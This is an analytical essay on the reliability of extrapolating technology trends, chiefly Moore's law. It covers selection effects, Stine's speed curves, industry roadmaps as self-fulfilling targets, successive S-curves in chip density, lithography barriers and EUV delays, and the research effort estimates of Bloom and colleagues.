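Even a fixed measure can mislead if someone chose it because its past growth was steady. Imagine 50 technologies, each with an even chance of keeping up its pace in any decade. After five decades, we would expect one or two to have kept up throughout by luck alone. A book about those survivors would describe fifty years of unbroken progress, although each would still have only an even chance of lasting another decade.

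Similar choices arise within a trend, because a graph of transistor counts needs a rule for which chips to include and when to date them. Moore labelled his redrawn 1979 curve a limit, and Tuomi notes that most of the 1977 and 1978 Intel chips on the same graph lay one to three orders of magnitude below it. The choice of date matters as much. A 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but dating it by volume shipped, which is closer to Moore's condition of lowest cost, puts it around 1983. With a two-year doubling time, that seven-year shift changes the chip's position relative to the trend by a factor of about 11.

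Moore made a choice of this kind when he checked his own forecast. For 1975 he used a charge-coupled memory that Intel was about to introduce. Tuomi points out that it stored 16,384 bits, but Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components and then calculated as though it had 64,000. The 1965 forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, which this memory probably wasn't, and Intel soon withdrew it. An Intel microprocessor of the same period had 4,500 transistors. Even that is far more than 160, so the growth still wasn't linear. But the close match between Moore's nine doublings and the ten he forecast depends on a generous choice of chip.

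The list of exponential technologies also has a selection problem. In The Technium, Kelly compares doubling times for disks, bandwidth, DNA sequencing and other products, all between 8 and 30 months. He acknowledges that he looked for examples of current exponential progress, and that most technical progress is neither exponential nor steady. The speed of electric motors, the fuel economy of engines and the hardness of steel did not qualify. He also excluded solar panels and batteries, which he said were improving steadily but not exponentially. Fourteen years later, Bits&Chips listed solar cells and batteries among the industries where costs fall along a predictable curve, so which technologies are included depends on when someone compiles the list.

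People also remember successful extrapolations better than failed ones. Moore's extrapolation of wafer sizes in 1975 was far too high, and it is much less famous than his law. In The Technium he recalls making it "just to demonstrate how ridiculous it is to extrapolate exponentials", but his forecast of component counts also extrapolated an exponential.

Moore's law is less exposed to this charge than most trends because Moore named the quantity in 1965, when its record was only six years long. Most of the growth since then comes from after the choice. The cost of computation is in a weaker position, since economists and futurists assembled the long series decades later. In its favour, cost per calculation is an obvious thing to measure, and the people who assembled it didn't need to search through dozens of alternatives. (Forecasters can also test a method on many technologies at once, provided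 that they don't leave out the ones that stalled.)

### The curve that seemed to predict the Moon landing

*The Technium* recounts a striking success for a trend curve outside computing, quoting Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*. In 1953, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speeds of vehicles over time. Extended forward, the curve reached the speed needed for orbit within four years and the speed needed to leave Earth soon after. Hardly anyone believed it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

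The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine gives an earlier version of the story in his 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. His dates are the same, and he adds that members of the office drew the curve to persuade people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should hurry up. Both accounts were written after Sputnik, and neither quotes a document from before the launch, so it is hard to know how precise the forecast was at the time.

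No ordinary extrapolation of the aircraft speed records reaches orbital speed in 1957. The Technium lists a first flight at 6.8 km/h in 1903, then 60 km/h in 1905, about 1,000 in 1947 and 1,215 in 1953. A constant exponential drawn from the 1903 flight to the 1953 record reaches orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, in 1983. Starting in 1905 gives 2003, and starting in 1947 gives about 2050. To reach orbit by 1957, the curve has to bend upwards even on a logarithmic axis, or switch from aircraft to rockets. Germany's V-2 missiles had already exceeded 5,000 km/h in the 1940s, so the predicted date depends heavily on when the person drawing the curve starts including rockets.

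Stine confirms that the curve bent upwards even on paper with a logarithmic scale for speed, so he also used a reversed logarithmic scale for time. Such a scale counts down to an end date T, and a straight line on it has the form v = A ÷ (T − t)^k, where v is speed, t is the date, and A and k are constants. The formula gives an infinite speed at T. Stine's curve turned upwards even on this paper, and he concluded that vehicles with people aboard would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He did not know how, but he inferred that a breakthrough must be coming.

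By 1982, the fastest anyone had travelled was still about 40,000 km/h, on Apollo 10's return from the Moon in 1969. The airspeed record for aircraft had stopped rising as well. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the pace to 129 mph a year. The series ends in 1976, when an American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft flew at 2,193.64 mph, a record that still stood in 2016 (General Aviation News, 2016).

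Stine's Sputnik date is famous because, of theَ predictions he made by extending curves in that essay, it was the one that came true. His other curves implied that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, that people born after 2000 would live forever unless they had an accident, and that all such trends would become vertical before the end of the century. Sullivan (1996) collected these in *PREDICTION*, a mailing list post, as a warning against naive extrapolation, but acknowledged that Moore's law had done better than most.

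The curve deserves some credit, because better-informed forecasters did worse at first. According to an editor's introduction to Stine's essay, *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion at the start of 1958, after Sputnik, and put the first person in orbit between 1970 and 1980 and the Moon landing in the 1990s. The curve at least had something happening in 1957. But when *Look* pooled the experts again two years later, they expected someone in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. Both of these forecasts were right, whereas Stine predicted infinite speed the following year.

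Broderick's remark that the landing came almost a third of a century sooner than Arthur C. Clarke had expected also needs a caveat, because Clarke's 1953 novel *Childhood's End* has a crewed Moon mission as early as 1975, according to the fan blog galacticjourney. This shows that an early landing was thinkable in 1953, though a date in a novel isn't a forecast.

The same blog suggests that the writers assumed somebody would have to build space rockets specially, at vast expense, and didn't foresee that the Air Force and Army would start work on giant missiles in 1954. Once superpowers were paying for rockets that could cross continents, those rockets were close to being able to reach orbit. Speeds stopped rising when nobody was willing to pay for more speed on the same scale. The curve didn't identify the cause of the rise, so people who trusted it in 1953 were right for a few years but had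 no way to tell when the rise would end.

### An industry that aimed at the forecast

Unlike the other charges, the charge that Moore's law is self-fulfilling comes from the industry's own leaders. In 1996 Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as quoted in The Technium, because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. According to Bits&Chips, he said for the law's fiftieth anniversary that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

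Companies that believed progress would continue still had to coordinate their work to achieve it. A new generation of chips requires finer masks, new light-sensitive coatings, better lenses and new test equipment, mostly from different suppliers. A supplier whose coating is ready three years before the lenses earns nothing from it until they arrive, and a coating that is three years late delays everyone else. In the 1990s, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, began publishing roadmaps to address this problem.

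1. The planners took the past rate of improvement and projected it forward, which gave a date for each future generation.
2. They worked out what each generation would require from every part of the process, such as the width of the lines that a coating must be able to form.
3. They compared those requirements with existing technology to find where research was missing.
4. Suppliers directed their research at the gaps, knowing what performance their customers would want and when.
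5. Chip makers planned products and factories for the same dates, because they expected the suppliers to deliver and their rivals to do the same.

Several participants quoted in The Technium describe the effect. Raj Gupta, who ran the materials company Rohm and Haas, said suppliers could see from the roadmap what performance the industry needed "and by which date". The historian David Brock credits the roadmap with turning Moore's law from a prediction into a self-fulfilling prophecy. Andrew Odlyzko of Bell Laboratories compared management's attitude to an order to double performance in 18 months or lose one's job.

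The American roadmap grew into the international one that Tuomi cites. It divided a chip's life into demonstration, introduction, volume production and lowest cost, and counted a chip as in production only when a second manufacturer followed the leader within three months. This gave suppliers a common definition of being on time. The last edition of the international roadmap is dated 2015. In 2016 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, launched a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which covers whole systems and their uses as well as chips.

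Targets seem to have changed the pace of progress as well as maintained it. Moore recalls in The Technium that once everyone recognised that a new generation came every three years, companies moved to every two years to get ahead of one another. "We changed the slope," he said. IBM, which owned the main patents on hard disks, improved their density by about 25% a year from 1956 to 1991. When smaller competitors began to catch up, IBM ordered an improvement of 60% a year, and by the late 1990s the rate exceeded 100%. Mark Kryder, the chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, guessed that doubling the rate would take less than twice the research money.

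Tuomi argues that new sources of demand drove the industry, rather than Moore's law. In his view, calculators, then minicomputers and mainframes, then the IBM personal computer, and then the internet each arrived in time to absorb the chips being made. When demand fell short, belief in the law didn't make up for it. In 1984, Moore recalls, demand turned out to be about a third of what customers had predicted, prices collapsed, and Intel closed about a dozen factories and dismissed a third of its workforce. It also gave up making standard memory chips, although it had a leading design ready, because the factories would have cost $400 million. But Tuomi weakens his case when he describes companies selling chips below cost in the hope that Moore's law would make them profitable later, because those companies were being driven by the law to some extent.

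Costs fell quickly both before common targets existed and in an industry without them, which is some evidence that such targets were not the main cause of exponential progress. In Nordhaus's series, the cost of computation fell by nearly four orders of magnitude in the twenty years before Moore's article and by two and a half in the twenty years after it. The cost of reading and writing DNA also fell exponentially before most people in the field believed it was doing so. The biophysicist Rob Carlson says in The Technium that reviewers of his first graphs knew of no evidence for the trend. He attributes most of the fall to new methods, parallel processing and cheaper chemicals, and thinks better computers contributed little.

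Kelly's other main example is weaker. Hard-disk density began its exponential rise in 1956, long before Kryder's law was named, but for 35 years a dominant company set the pace, much as an industry roadmap would. Kelly also reports that the cost of telecommunications halved every 79 months until deregulation in about 1993 and every 12 months afterwards, which suggests that competition can matter far more than any published curve.

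The industry's target may explain why the trend is regular better than it explains why the trend exists. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations*, the computer scientist Peter Denning allows that the law "might be a self-fulfilling law" but finds it mysterious that the doubling comes at a constant rate and not in spurts. A shared schedule would explain much of this, because it holds back suppliers who could move early and puts pressure on those who are late. The trend is also less regular than Denning assumes, since doubling times on Intel's processors ranged from 22 to 54 months.

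If the roadmaps caused much of the progress they forecast, the data are not independent of the forecast. When twenty suppliers meet the same deadline because they all read the same document, their success is closer to one confirmation than twenty. A decade of chips delivered on schedule is also poor evidence of what would have happened without the schedule.

The forecast can still be reliable even if the industry uses it as a target. Trains run on time largely because drivers follow the timetable, and passengers are right to rely on it for that reason. Similarly, a target that a rich industry is trying hard to meet may well be a better guide than a trend line that nobody knows about. But a timetable is reliable only while the railway keeps running, and firms that share a plan can all run into trouble at once. Extrapolating the trend therefore also requires predicting whether enough companies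 will go on competing, whether customers will keep paying, and whether the targets are physically possible.

The end of the international roadmap provides little evidence on this, because its effect is hard to separate from other changes. After 2015, ordinary processors almost stopped getting cheaper for a given performance, while AI chips continued to improve. But miniaturization was already becoming harder and more expensive, and demand moved towards AI over the same years.

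### Fixing the terms in advance

A forecaster can avoid redefinition and most selection after the fact by choosing, before looking at the outcome, the metric, the start date of the data, the rate, and the result that would count as failure.

The metric should measure what the forecast's user wants to buy. For someone planning a large calculation, that is the inflation-adjusted price of a stated kind of arithmetic at a stated precision, and the forecaster must decide whether to include the server and electricity. The forecaster also needs a rule for replacing outdated tests. The makers of processor benchmarks have revised them repeatedly and, as Tuomi notes, deliberately made new versions incompatible with old ones. Somebody will therefore have to link the scores, and it is better to choose the method before knowing which one gives the nicer-looking trend.

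Moving the start date by a few years can change the answer a great deal. For aircraft, starting the curve in 1905 instead of 1903 delays the predicted date of orbital speed by twenty years. Choosing the start date by a rule, such as "all data since 1945" or "the last twenty years", is less open to abuse than choosing it for the slope it produces. The rate then needs to be a number with a range, because "exponential growth" covers both the top and the bottom row of the table of doubling times above.

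Moore's 1965 forecast nearly meets these conditions. It specified a quantity, a rate and a final year, and its data began with the transistor of 1959. But it had no failure criterion, and by the time Moore scored it, the metric had shifted from the chip with the lowest cost per component to the most complex chip. The 18-month version of the law usually has no start date, end date or agreed quantity.

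A forecast for AI chips could avoid circularity by fixing its measure in advance. Suppose a forecaster predicts at the end of 2026 that performance per dollar, at a stated numerical precision and in constant prices, will grow 30% a year, or 3.7-fold by the end of 2031. The recent rates of 21% and 49% would give 2.6-fold and 7.3-fold, which could serve as the limits of an acceptable result. If performance per dollar has only doubled by then, the forecast has failed, even if the transistor count or some newer measure has risen tenfold.

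## How uncertain breakthroughs can produce a steady trend

A forecaster who predicts that AI chips will gain 30% a year in performance per dollar does not have to name the inventions that will produce the gain. Any particular invention might fail, but a total can be much more predictable than its parts. For example, an insurer can predict its yearly payout for house fires fairly well without knowing whose house will burn down.

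In computing, new technologies have replaced old ones that were reaching their limits, and several candidates have often competed to solve the same problem. Overall progress has also combined many separate improvements, so good and bad surprises have partly cancelled out. These three mechanisms can each break down, but under different conditions.

### One technology taking over from another

A single technology often follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limit. The usual formula for such a curve is

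dn/dt = a × n × (1 − n ÷ N)

where n is the level reached so far, N is the limit and a is the initial growth rate. While n is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As n approaches N, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops.

Denning and Lewis (2017), in *Communications of the ACM*, use this formula for the number of people who adopt a technology. They argue that companies sustain exponential growth by "technology jumping", or moving to a new S-curve when the old one flattens. One of their examples is the switch to chips with several parallel processors after heat prevented designers from raising clock speeds further. They conclude that exponential growth will probably continue for decades.

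The formula alone can't justify that conclusion, because it describes one curve and doesn't explain what produces the next. A series of S-curves follows a straight line on a logarithmic axis only if each limit exceeds the last by about the same ratio and the new technologies arrive at about the same interval. If each limit is ten times the last and a new technology arrives every nine years, the quantity doubles every 2.7 years on average. If the interval is 18 years, it doubles every 5.4 years. In some fields, no successor is in sight. Denning and Lewis themselves point out that nobody knows how to build a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, which would take about six more doublings of fuel economy.

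In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) looked for successive S-curves in real data. They took the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, using Fairchild's early circuits and then Intel's processors, and counted transistors per square millimetre so that chips did not score higher just for being bigger. Six overlapping S-curves fitted the data better than an exponential that doubled every 17 months until 1973 and every 33 months afterwards. In a typical S-curve, density rose about tenfold in six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

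| Wave | Midpoint | Years from 10% to 90% of its limit | Limit, transistors per mm² | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | – |
| 2 | 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | 19 |
| 3 | 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | 8 |
| 4 | 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | 11 |
| 5 | 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 | 22 |
| 6 | 2008 | 9.5 | 8.9 million | 13 |

(The published table lists the last limit as 10^9.95, or about nine billion. This must be a slip for 10^6.95, because the confidence interval beside it runs from 10^6.9 to 10^7.0.)

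The midpoints are 6 to 11 years apart, and each limit is 8 to 22 times the one before. These steps are regular enough to look like a straight line on a logarithmic scale over a long period. Tenfold growth every nine years is a doubling every 33 months, the same rate as the exponential that Burg and Ausubel fitted to the years after 1973.

They tentatively link the waves to particular technologies, such as the first to the flat silicon transistor of 1959 and the last to printing with deep-ultraviolet laser light. Researchers had demonstrated deep-ultraviolet printing in 1982, 26 years before the midpoint of the last wave. If the link is right, this successor technology was available long before the industry depended on it.

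The evidence for the six waves is open to doubt. The model has 18 adjustable numbers and was fitted to at most 55 yearly data points. The statistical test used to choose it penalises extra parameters, but the procedure for finding waves favoured flat stretches, and a record of Intel's densest chip will be flat whenever Intel goes a few years without a new manufacturing process. The data are therefore good evidence that Intel progressed in bursts, but weaker evidence that the whole industry did.

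A trend sustained by successive technologies can also weaken gradually, because a new technology may arrive on time but bring a smaller gain. *Soft Machines' Moore’s Law, past and future*, an essay by the physicist Richard Jones, tracks the smallest area a transistor needs. When flat transistors could shrink no further, manufacturers turned the channel that carries the current on its side to make a fin, and from 2012 this design kept the trend going for about a decade. They have since begun to replace the fin with tiny wires completely surrounded by the controlling electrode, but the pace of shrinking has levelled off. Burg and Ausubel speculated about a similar decline. They fitted another S-curve through the midpoints of their six waves, and it levelled off after one or two more waves.

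### Several candidates for the same step

Suppose five candidate technologies could each deliver the next step of a trend, and each independently has a 40% chance of being ready on time. The probability that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 92%. An expert would be right to doubt each candidate, even though the step is very likely to happen.

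But progress over many orders of magnitude requires many steps. The probability that ten such steps in a row all succeed on time is 0.922¹⁰, or only about 45%. That figure depends heavily on how many candidates each step has and whether they can fail together.

| Candidates for each step, each with a 40% chance | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that ten in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 0.01% |
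| Three, independent | 78% | 9% |
| Five, independent | 92% | 45% |
| Nine, independent | 99% | 90% |
| Five, with a 20% chance of a shared obstacle | 78% | 8% |

In the last row, there is a 20% chance at each step that all five candidates fail for a shared reason, such as a missing material or a collapse in funding. Otherwise each has a 50% chance of success, so its overall chance is still 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 78%. Five candidates with this shared risk are therefore about as likely to produce at least one success as three independent ones.

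The 45% is the chance that all ten steps arrive on time, but a missed date usually causes a delay, not a permanent stop. Suppose each step is due two years after the last, and if every candidate misses the date, they all get another two years with the same chances. The ten steps then take 21.7 years on average instead of 20, with a 94% chance of taking no more than 24. If a missed date ended the trend for good, the chance of ever completing all ten would remain 45%.

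The chip industry had a delay of this kind around 1980. According to the *Chip History Center's Lithography tool and competitive transition history*, a new generation of memory chips stalled in 1978 because the equipment for printing circuits wasn't good enough. Some people feared that nobody would get past a "one-micron barrier", and Moore's law did not resume until 1982. If the number of components doubles every two years, a four-year pause leaves every later chip with a quarter of the components the old trend predicted. An error of that size would ruin a company's product plan, but it is small in a forecast that spans nine orders of magnitude.

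The calculation also treats the supply of candidates as fixed, although each one costs money to develop. If the industry can afford only one serious attempt, the first row of the table applies.

### Averaging over many parts

Even when no single problem has several solutions, a total can change steadily because it has many parts. Suppose a product's cost is divided equally among n parts. The cost of each part falls by 20% in an average year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so a fall of 40% or no fall would not be unusual. If the parts vary independently, the standard deviation for the whole product is 20 ÷ √n points. If every pair of parts has a correlation of r, it is 20 × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r) points.

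| Number of equal parts | Standard deviation of the yearly fall, independent parts | With a correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 4 | 10 | 13 |
| 25 | 4 | 11 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 |

With 100 independent parts, the noise is a tenth of that of one part. If each pair of parts has a correlation of 0.25, the noise never falls below half that of one part, however many parts there are. Noise also stays high when one part dominates. If one part makes up half of the cost and 50 others make up 1% each, the effective number of parts is 1 ÷ (0.5² + 50 × 0.01²), or about four.

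These sums assume that each part improves at a given rate. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues instead simulated the search for improvements. In the simplest version of their model, each component affects itself and d − 1 others, and each attempt at innovation has four steps.

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components whose cost depends on it, including itself.
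3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the changes if the combined cost of the group has fallen, and otherwise discard them.

Suppose a technology has a single component, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost uniformly between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a new draw is cheaper with probability c, so improvements continue but become rarer as the cost falls. A successful draw cuts the cost by c/2 on average. The cost therefore falls by about c²/2 per attempt, so it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

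In the general case, cost after t attempts is proportional to t^(−1/(γd)), where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component and d is the number of components each one affects, counting itself. If γ is 1, a tenfold fall in cost takes about ten times as many attempts when components are independent, and a thousand times as many when each component affects two others. The total number of components does not affect this long-run rate.

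A technology's design affects how steadily it improves. When components differ in how many others they affect, some improve more slowly than the rest and come to account for most of the cost. McNerney and colleagues compared several designs with seven components, running each simulation 50,000 times. When four components tied for slowest, costs fell smoothly because chance variations in the four partly cancelled out. When one component was slower than all the others, the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. Progress in such a design becomes less steady over time as the slowest component makes up more of the cost.

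The model's simplifying assumptions include blind trial and error and fixed connections between components. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory (2016)* criticizes models of this family for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. McNerney and colleagues proposed checking their predictions against the designs and cost histories of real products, but did not do so in their paper. Their result explains better why progress can be smooth than why it is exponential. In the model, cost depends on the number of attempts, not on the date, so it falls exponentially over time only if attempts grow exponentially.

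Averaging applies to parts whose contributions add up, and to factors that multiply, because their logarithms add up. It doesn't apply when every part has to work. If a new process needs ten things and each has an independent 95% chance of being ready, the chance that all ten are ready is only 60%, and each additional requirement lowers that chance.

### Barriers that gave way

Lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, is a good test of these mechanisms because experts made dated predictions about it for decades. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, called the resist. The finest detail it can print is given by the Rayleigh criterion:

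resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k₁ depends on the mask, the resist and how well the manufacturer controls the process.

*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) reports that industry experts began confidently predicting the end of optical lithography in 1977. They assumed a k₁ of 1.0, a numerical aperture of at most 0.167, and a shortest usable wavelength of about 240 nanometres, which gives a resolution limit of 1.44 microns. They expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

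The limit on the aperture seemed to be physical, but it depended on a margin that manufacturers were used to. Wafers are not perfectly flat, so a machine must keep the image sharp over a certain depth. This depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength ÷ aperture². Manufacturers wanted it to be at least three times the resolution, which is wavelength ÷ aperture. That limited the aperture to 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167, whatever the wavelength. When they learned to manage with a depth of focus equal to the resolution, the limit rose to 0.5.

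The leading machines of the 1970s also focused light with mirrors, which were hard to adapt to larger apertures. Machines with lenses appeared in 1978, and Nikon and Canon then made unexpected advances in lens design. Better resists and process control lowered k₁ to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in laboratories.

By 1994, experts had moved their estimate of the limit of optical lithography to about 0.2 microns. At the industry's pace, this implied that another technology would replace it at the leading edge within three or four years. That was also wrong, as the industry still relied on 193-nanometre light throughout the 2010s, according to Soft Machines.

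In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Goossens puts k₁ below 0.30 for the most demanding layers. The best 193-nanometre machines reach an aperture of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Together these give a resolution of 0.30 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 43 nanometres, which is 33 times finer than the limit of 1977. The shorter wavelength contributed a factor of only 1.24. The aperture and k₁, which the experts of 1977 had treated as fixed, contributed factors of 8.1 and 3.3, so the resolution would have improved 27-fold even if the wavelength had stayed at 240 nanometres.

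Not every barrier has been overcome. When Dennard scaling failed, processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly, and no substitute restored the old pace.

### Replacements that failed while the trend continued

The experts of 1977 had good reasons to favour electron beams. According to Pease, researchers had used a focused beam to draw lines narrower than 100 nanometres in 1960 and made a 10-nanometre feature three years later. But a beam fine enough to draw small details is slow. Henderson recounts that in 1982 one trade journal called X-rays "Optical's Heir", and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. But the method needed powerful, extremely expensive X-ray sources and fragile masks drawn at the same size as the final pattern.

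Neither technology replaced light in mass production. Electron beams did become useful for making more accurate masks, according to *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* in *Solid State Technology*. These masks helped extend the life of optical lithography, which electron beams were supposed to replace.

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) studied all ten generations of lithography equipment introduced between 1972 and 2009. At launch, each offered better resolution than the dominant generation. Some became dominant almost immediately and others took years, while those using electron beams, X-rays and 157-nanometre light were never widely adopted. Manufacturers still progressed steadily along the path that Moore's law predicts.

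To explain the differences, Adner and Kapoor looked at the masks and resists that a new machine needs, and at how much room the old technology had to improve. A machine with excellent resolution is no use until suitable masks and resists exist. This is a shared obstacle of the kind in the table above, because several new machines may need similar advances in materials. The old technology is also a candidate, and in lithography it was often the one that succeeded.

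Henderson emphasised unexpected improvements in optical lithography, but they blame the failure of X-ray lithography largely on its own problems. The difference matters for forecasting because a replacement that fails only because the existing technology keeps improving is no cause for alarm, while one that fails because of its own problems may also be unavailable when the existing technology reaches its limit.

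The failure of 157-nanometre light fits the first explanation better. In 2002 the industry planned to move from 193 to 157 nanometres. According to *The Fab's Lithography Wars*, Burn Lin of the chip manufacturer TSMC told a workshop that July that the plan was a fantasy. Water offered an alternative, because passing 193-nanometre light through it shortens the wavelength to about 134 nanometres. Immersion machines, which used water, took over soon after they went on sale, while 157-nanometre machines never took over. A forecaster who doubted the official plan would have been right, but wrong to conclude that progress would stop.

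### The long wait for extreme ultraviolet

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, reached mass production much later than the industry had expected. *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?* (Hogan, December 2002) reported that the industry expected its most advanced machines to use EUV light by the end of the decade.

Earlier that year, an expert had written that EUV or a form of electron-beam printing would be necessary for the 45-nanometre generation of chips, unless there was "some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced". *Optics & Photonics News' A roadmap for optical lithography* quotes this, and adds that the industry then reached that generation with ordinary optical lithography and without any fanfare. (The expert's forecast was more careful than it sounds, since immersion arguably was such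 an invention.)

The expected date then kept moving. Around the time of the 45-nanometre generation, siliconindia's *The triumph of modern lithography* put the first tentative use of EUV at 22 nanometres. In April 2014, EEJournal observed that EUV was still not ready despite enormous investment. Manufacturers adopted it for their most advanced chips around 2020, roughly a decade later than Hogan had reported.

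A single exposure with 193-nanometre light can't print lines much closer than about 80 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre. Manufacturers got past this limit with multiple patterning. One method is to divide a dense pattern between two or more masks, each with more widely spaced lines, and expose them one after another so that the lines interleave. Another is to deposit a thin layer on both sides of each printed line and then remove the line itself, which leaves two lines in place of one.

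Multiple patterning allowed chips to become denser without EUV, but it needed more masks and processing for each layer, so part of the effect of EUV's delay was a higher manufacturing cost. In 2014, EEJournal expected manufacturers to use EUV only for the few layers where the alternatives were even more expensive. Someone who measured only transistor density would have missed this added cost. Forecasters of computing cost therefore can't assume that a substitute that keeps density on trend will also keep cost on trend.

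It is uncertain which technology will follow EUV. In March 2026, *TechInsights' SPIE ALP- Are there no more wavelengths?* described proposals to use still shorter wavelengths and to print with helium atoms, and warned that both lack much of the infrastructure they need. It compared them with the many next-generation technologies of earlier decades, of which only EUV succeeded. The start-up Substrate is returning to X-rays, with a particle accelerator as its light source, an approach that *TechInsights' Substrate X-Ray Lithography* considers very similar to what IBM demonstrated in the early 1990s. These candidates' chances of success are probably not independent, because all of them need new supporting technology. Leading manufacturers already depend on a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, for their EUV machines.

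### Doubting one invention and doubting the trend

Doubt about one invention should change a forecast less when other inventions could do the same job. In the earlier example of five independent candidates, if bad news lowers one candidate's chance of success from 40% to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 92% to 88%. If there were no other candidates, it would fall from 40% to 10%.

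Bad news about something all five candidates need is much more serious. In the shared-obstacle example, raising the obstacle's probability from 20% to 40% lowers the chance of success from 78% to 58%, even though nobody has learned anything new about any particular candidate.

Doubts about a specific invention may still help predict dates and costs. People who doubted EUV in 2014 were right that it would be late, and a company planning a factory needed to know that. Confidence in a specific invention calls for the same caution, since the industry's official plan to use 157-nanometre light failed while the trend continued.

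It is harder to know how many candidates to count. The experts of 1977 did not foresee most of the improvements that kept optical lithography going, so a list of known options may well be too short. But a forecaster can't add unlimited unknown inventions to the list, because some problems aren't solved in time. Similar steps in the past give a rough idea of how often an unlisted solution turns up, if the forecaster includes the steps where none did. That estimate is much more useful for doubts about one machine or material than for doubts that apply to every candidate, such as whether anyone will pay for the next generation or whether the parts would have to be smaller than atoms.

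## The growing research, investment and production behind the trend

The chip industry could pursue several candidates for each step partly because it kept spending more on research. A graph of transistor counts doesn't show that spending. If each doubling costs more than the one before, anyone who extrapolates the trend is also assuming that spending will keep rising.

### Research effort since 1971

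Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the research behind Moore's law using a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever. To test this, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that transistors per chip grew at a steady 35% a year in natural logarithms, or doubled every two years, from 1971 to 2014. It measures research effort by adding up the research budgets of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers, then dividing by the average income of American men with a college degree. This gives roughly the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

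Research effort rose 18-fold in those 43 years, or about 7% a year. Assuming the growth rate stayed constant, research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. The 2020 journal version by Bloom and colleagues reports the same figure. If growth slowed over the period, productivity fell by even more.

The size of the increase depends on which research counts.

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 |
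|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| Each firm's research, scaled by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer memory makers given half weight | 11-fold |
| All research by chip firms, with conglomerates and newer memory makers given less weight | 26-fold |
| Intel alone, scaled by patents | 347-fold |

The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry, because Intel was tiny in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4% of the research in the main estimate. But even by the lowest figure in the table, research effort doubled every 14 or 15 years.

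These numbers also allow a rough estimate of what would happen if research effort stopped growing. Suppose research productivity fell because each improvement made the next one harder, which Bloom and colleagues think likely. If the relationship seen from 1971 to 2014 continued to hold, transistor counts would still grow under constant effort, but no longer exponentially. They would multiply by about (1 + 0.067t)^5.2 after t years, which is about 80-fold in 20 years, compared with 1,000-fold if effort kept growing.

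### Objections to the eighteenfold figure

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), Guzey, Rischel and colleagues objected that the conclusion depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the same period.

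This is a good objection to the paper's title, but it matters little for forecasting. Forecasters want to know whether constant effort can sustain a constant percentage growth rate, which doesn't depend on how anyone defines an idea. Guzey and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix.

Their other objections concern the measurement of effort. They start from the eightfold estimate, which leaves out research unrelated to semiconductors, and make three further adjustments:

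1. Semiconductor research now covers solar cells, sensors and many other products as well as denser chips. If the number of such uses doubled, the increase in relevant effort falls from eightfold to fourfold.
2. Software firms may have attracted the most gifted engineers. If the typical chip researcher is now a quarter as productive for this reason, the increase disappears.
3. Older, more bureaucratic companies may get half as much out of each researcher. In that case, the effort needed for a doubling has halved.

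Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise, and they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. They have evidence that pay doesn't track talent very closely. For example, Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned only about 1.2 times the average graduate's income when he worked at Hewlett-Packard in 1976. But they have no direct measurement of how talent in the chip industry changed. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that the effective number of constant-quality researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005.

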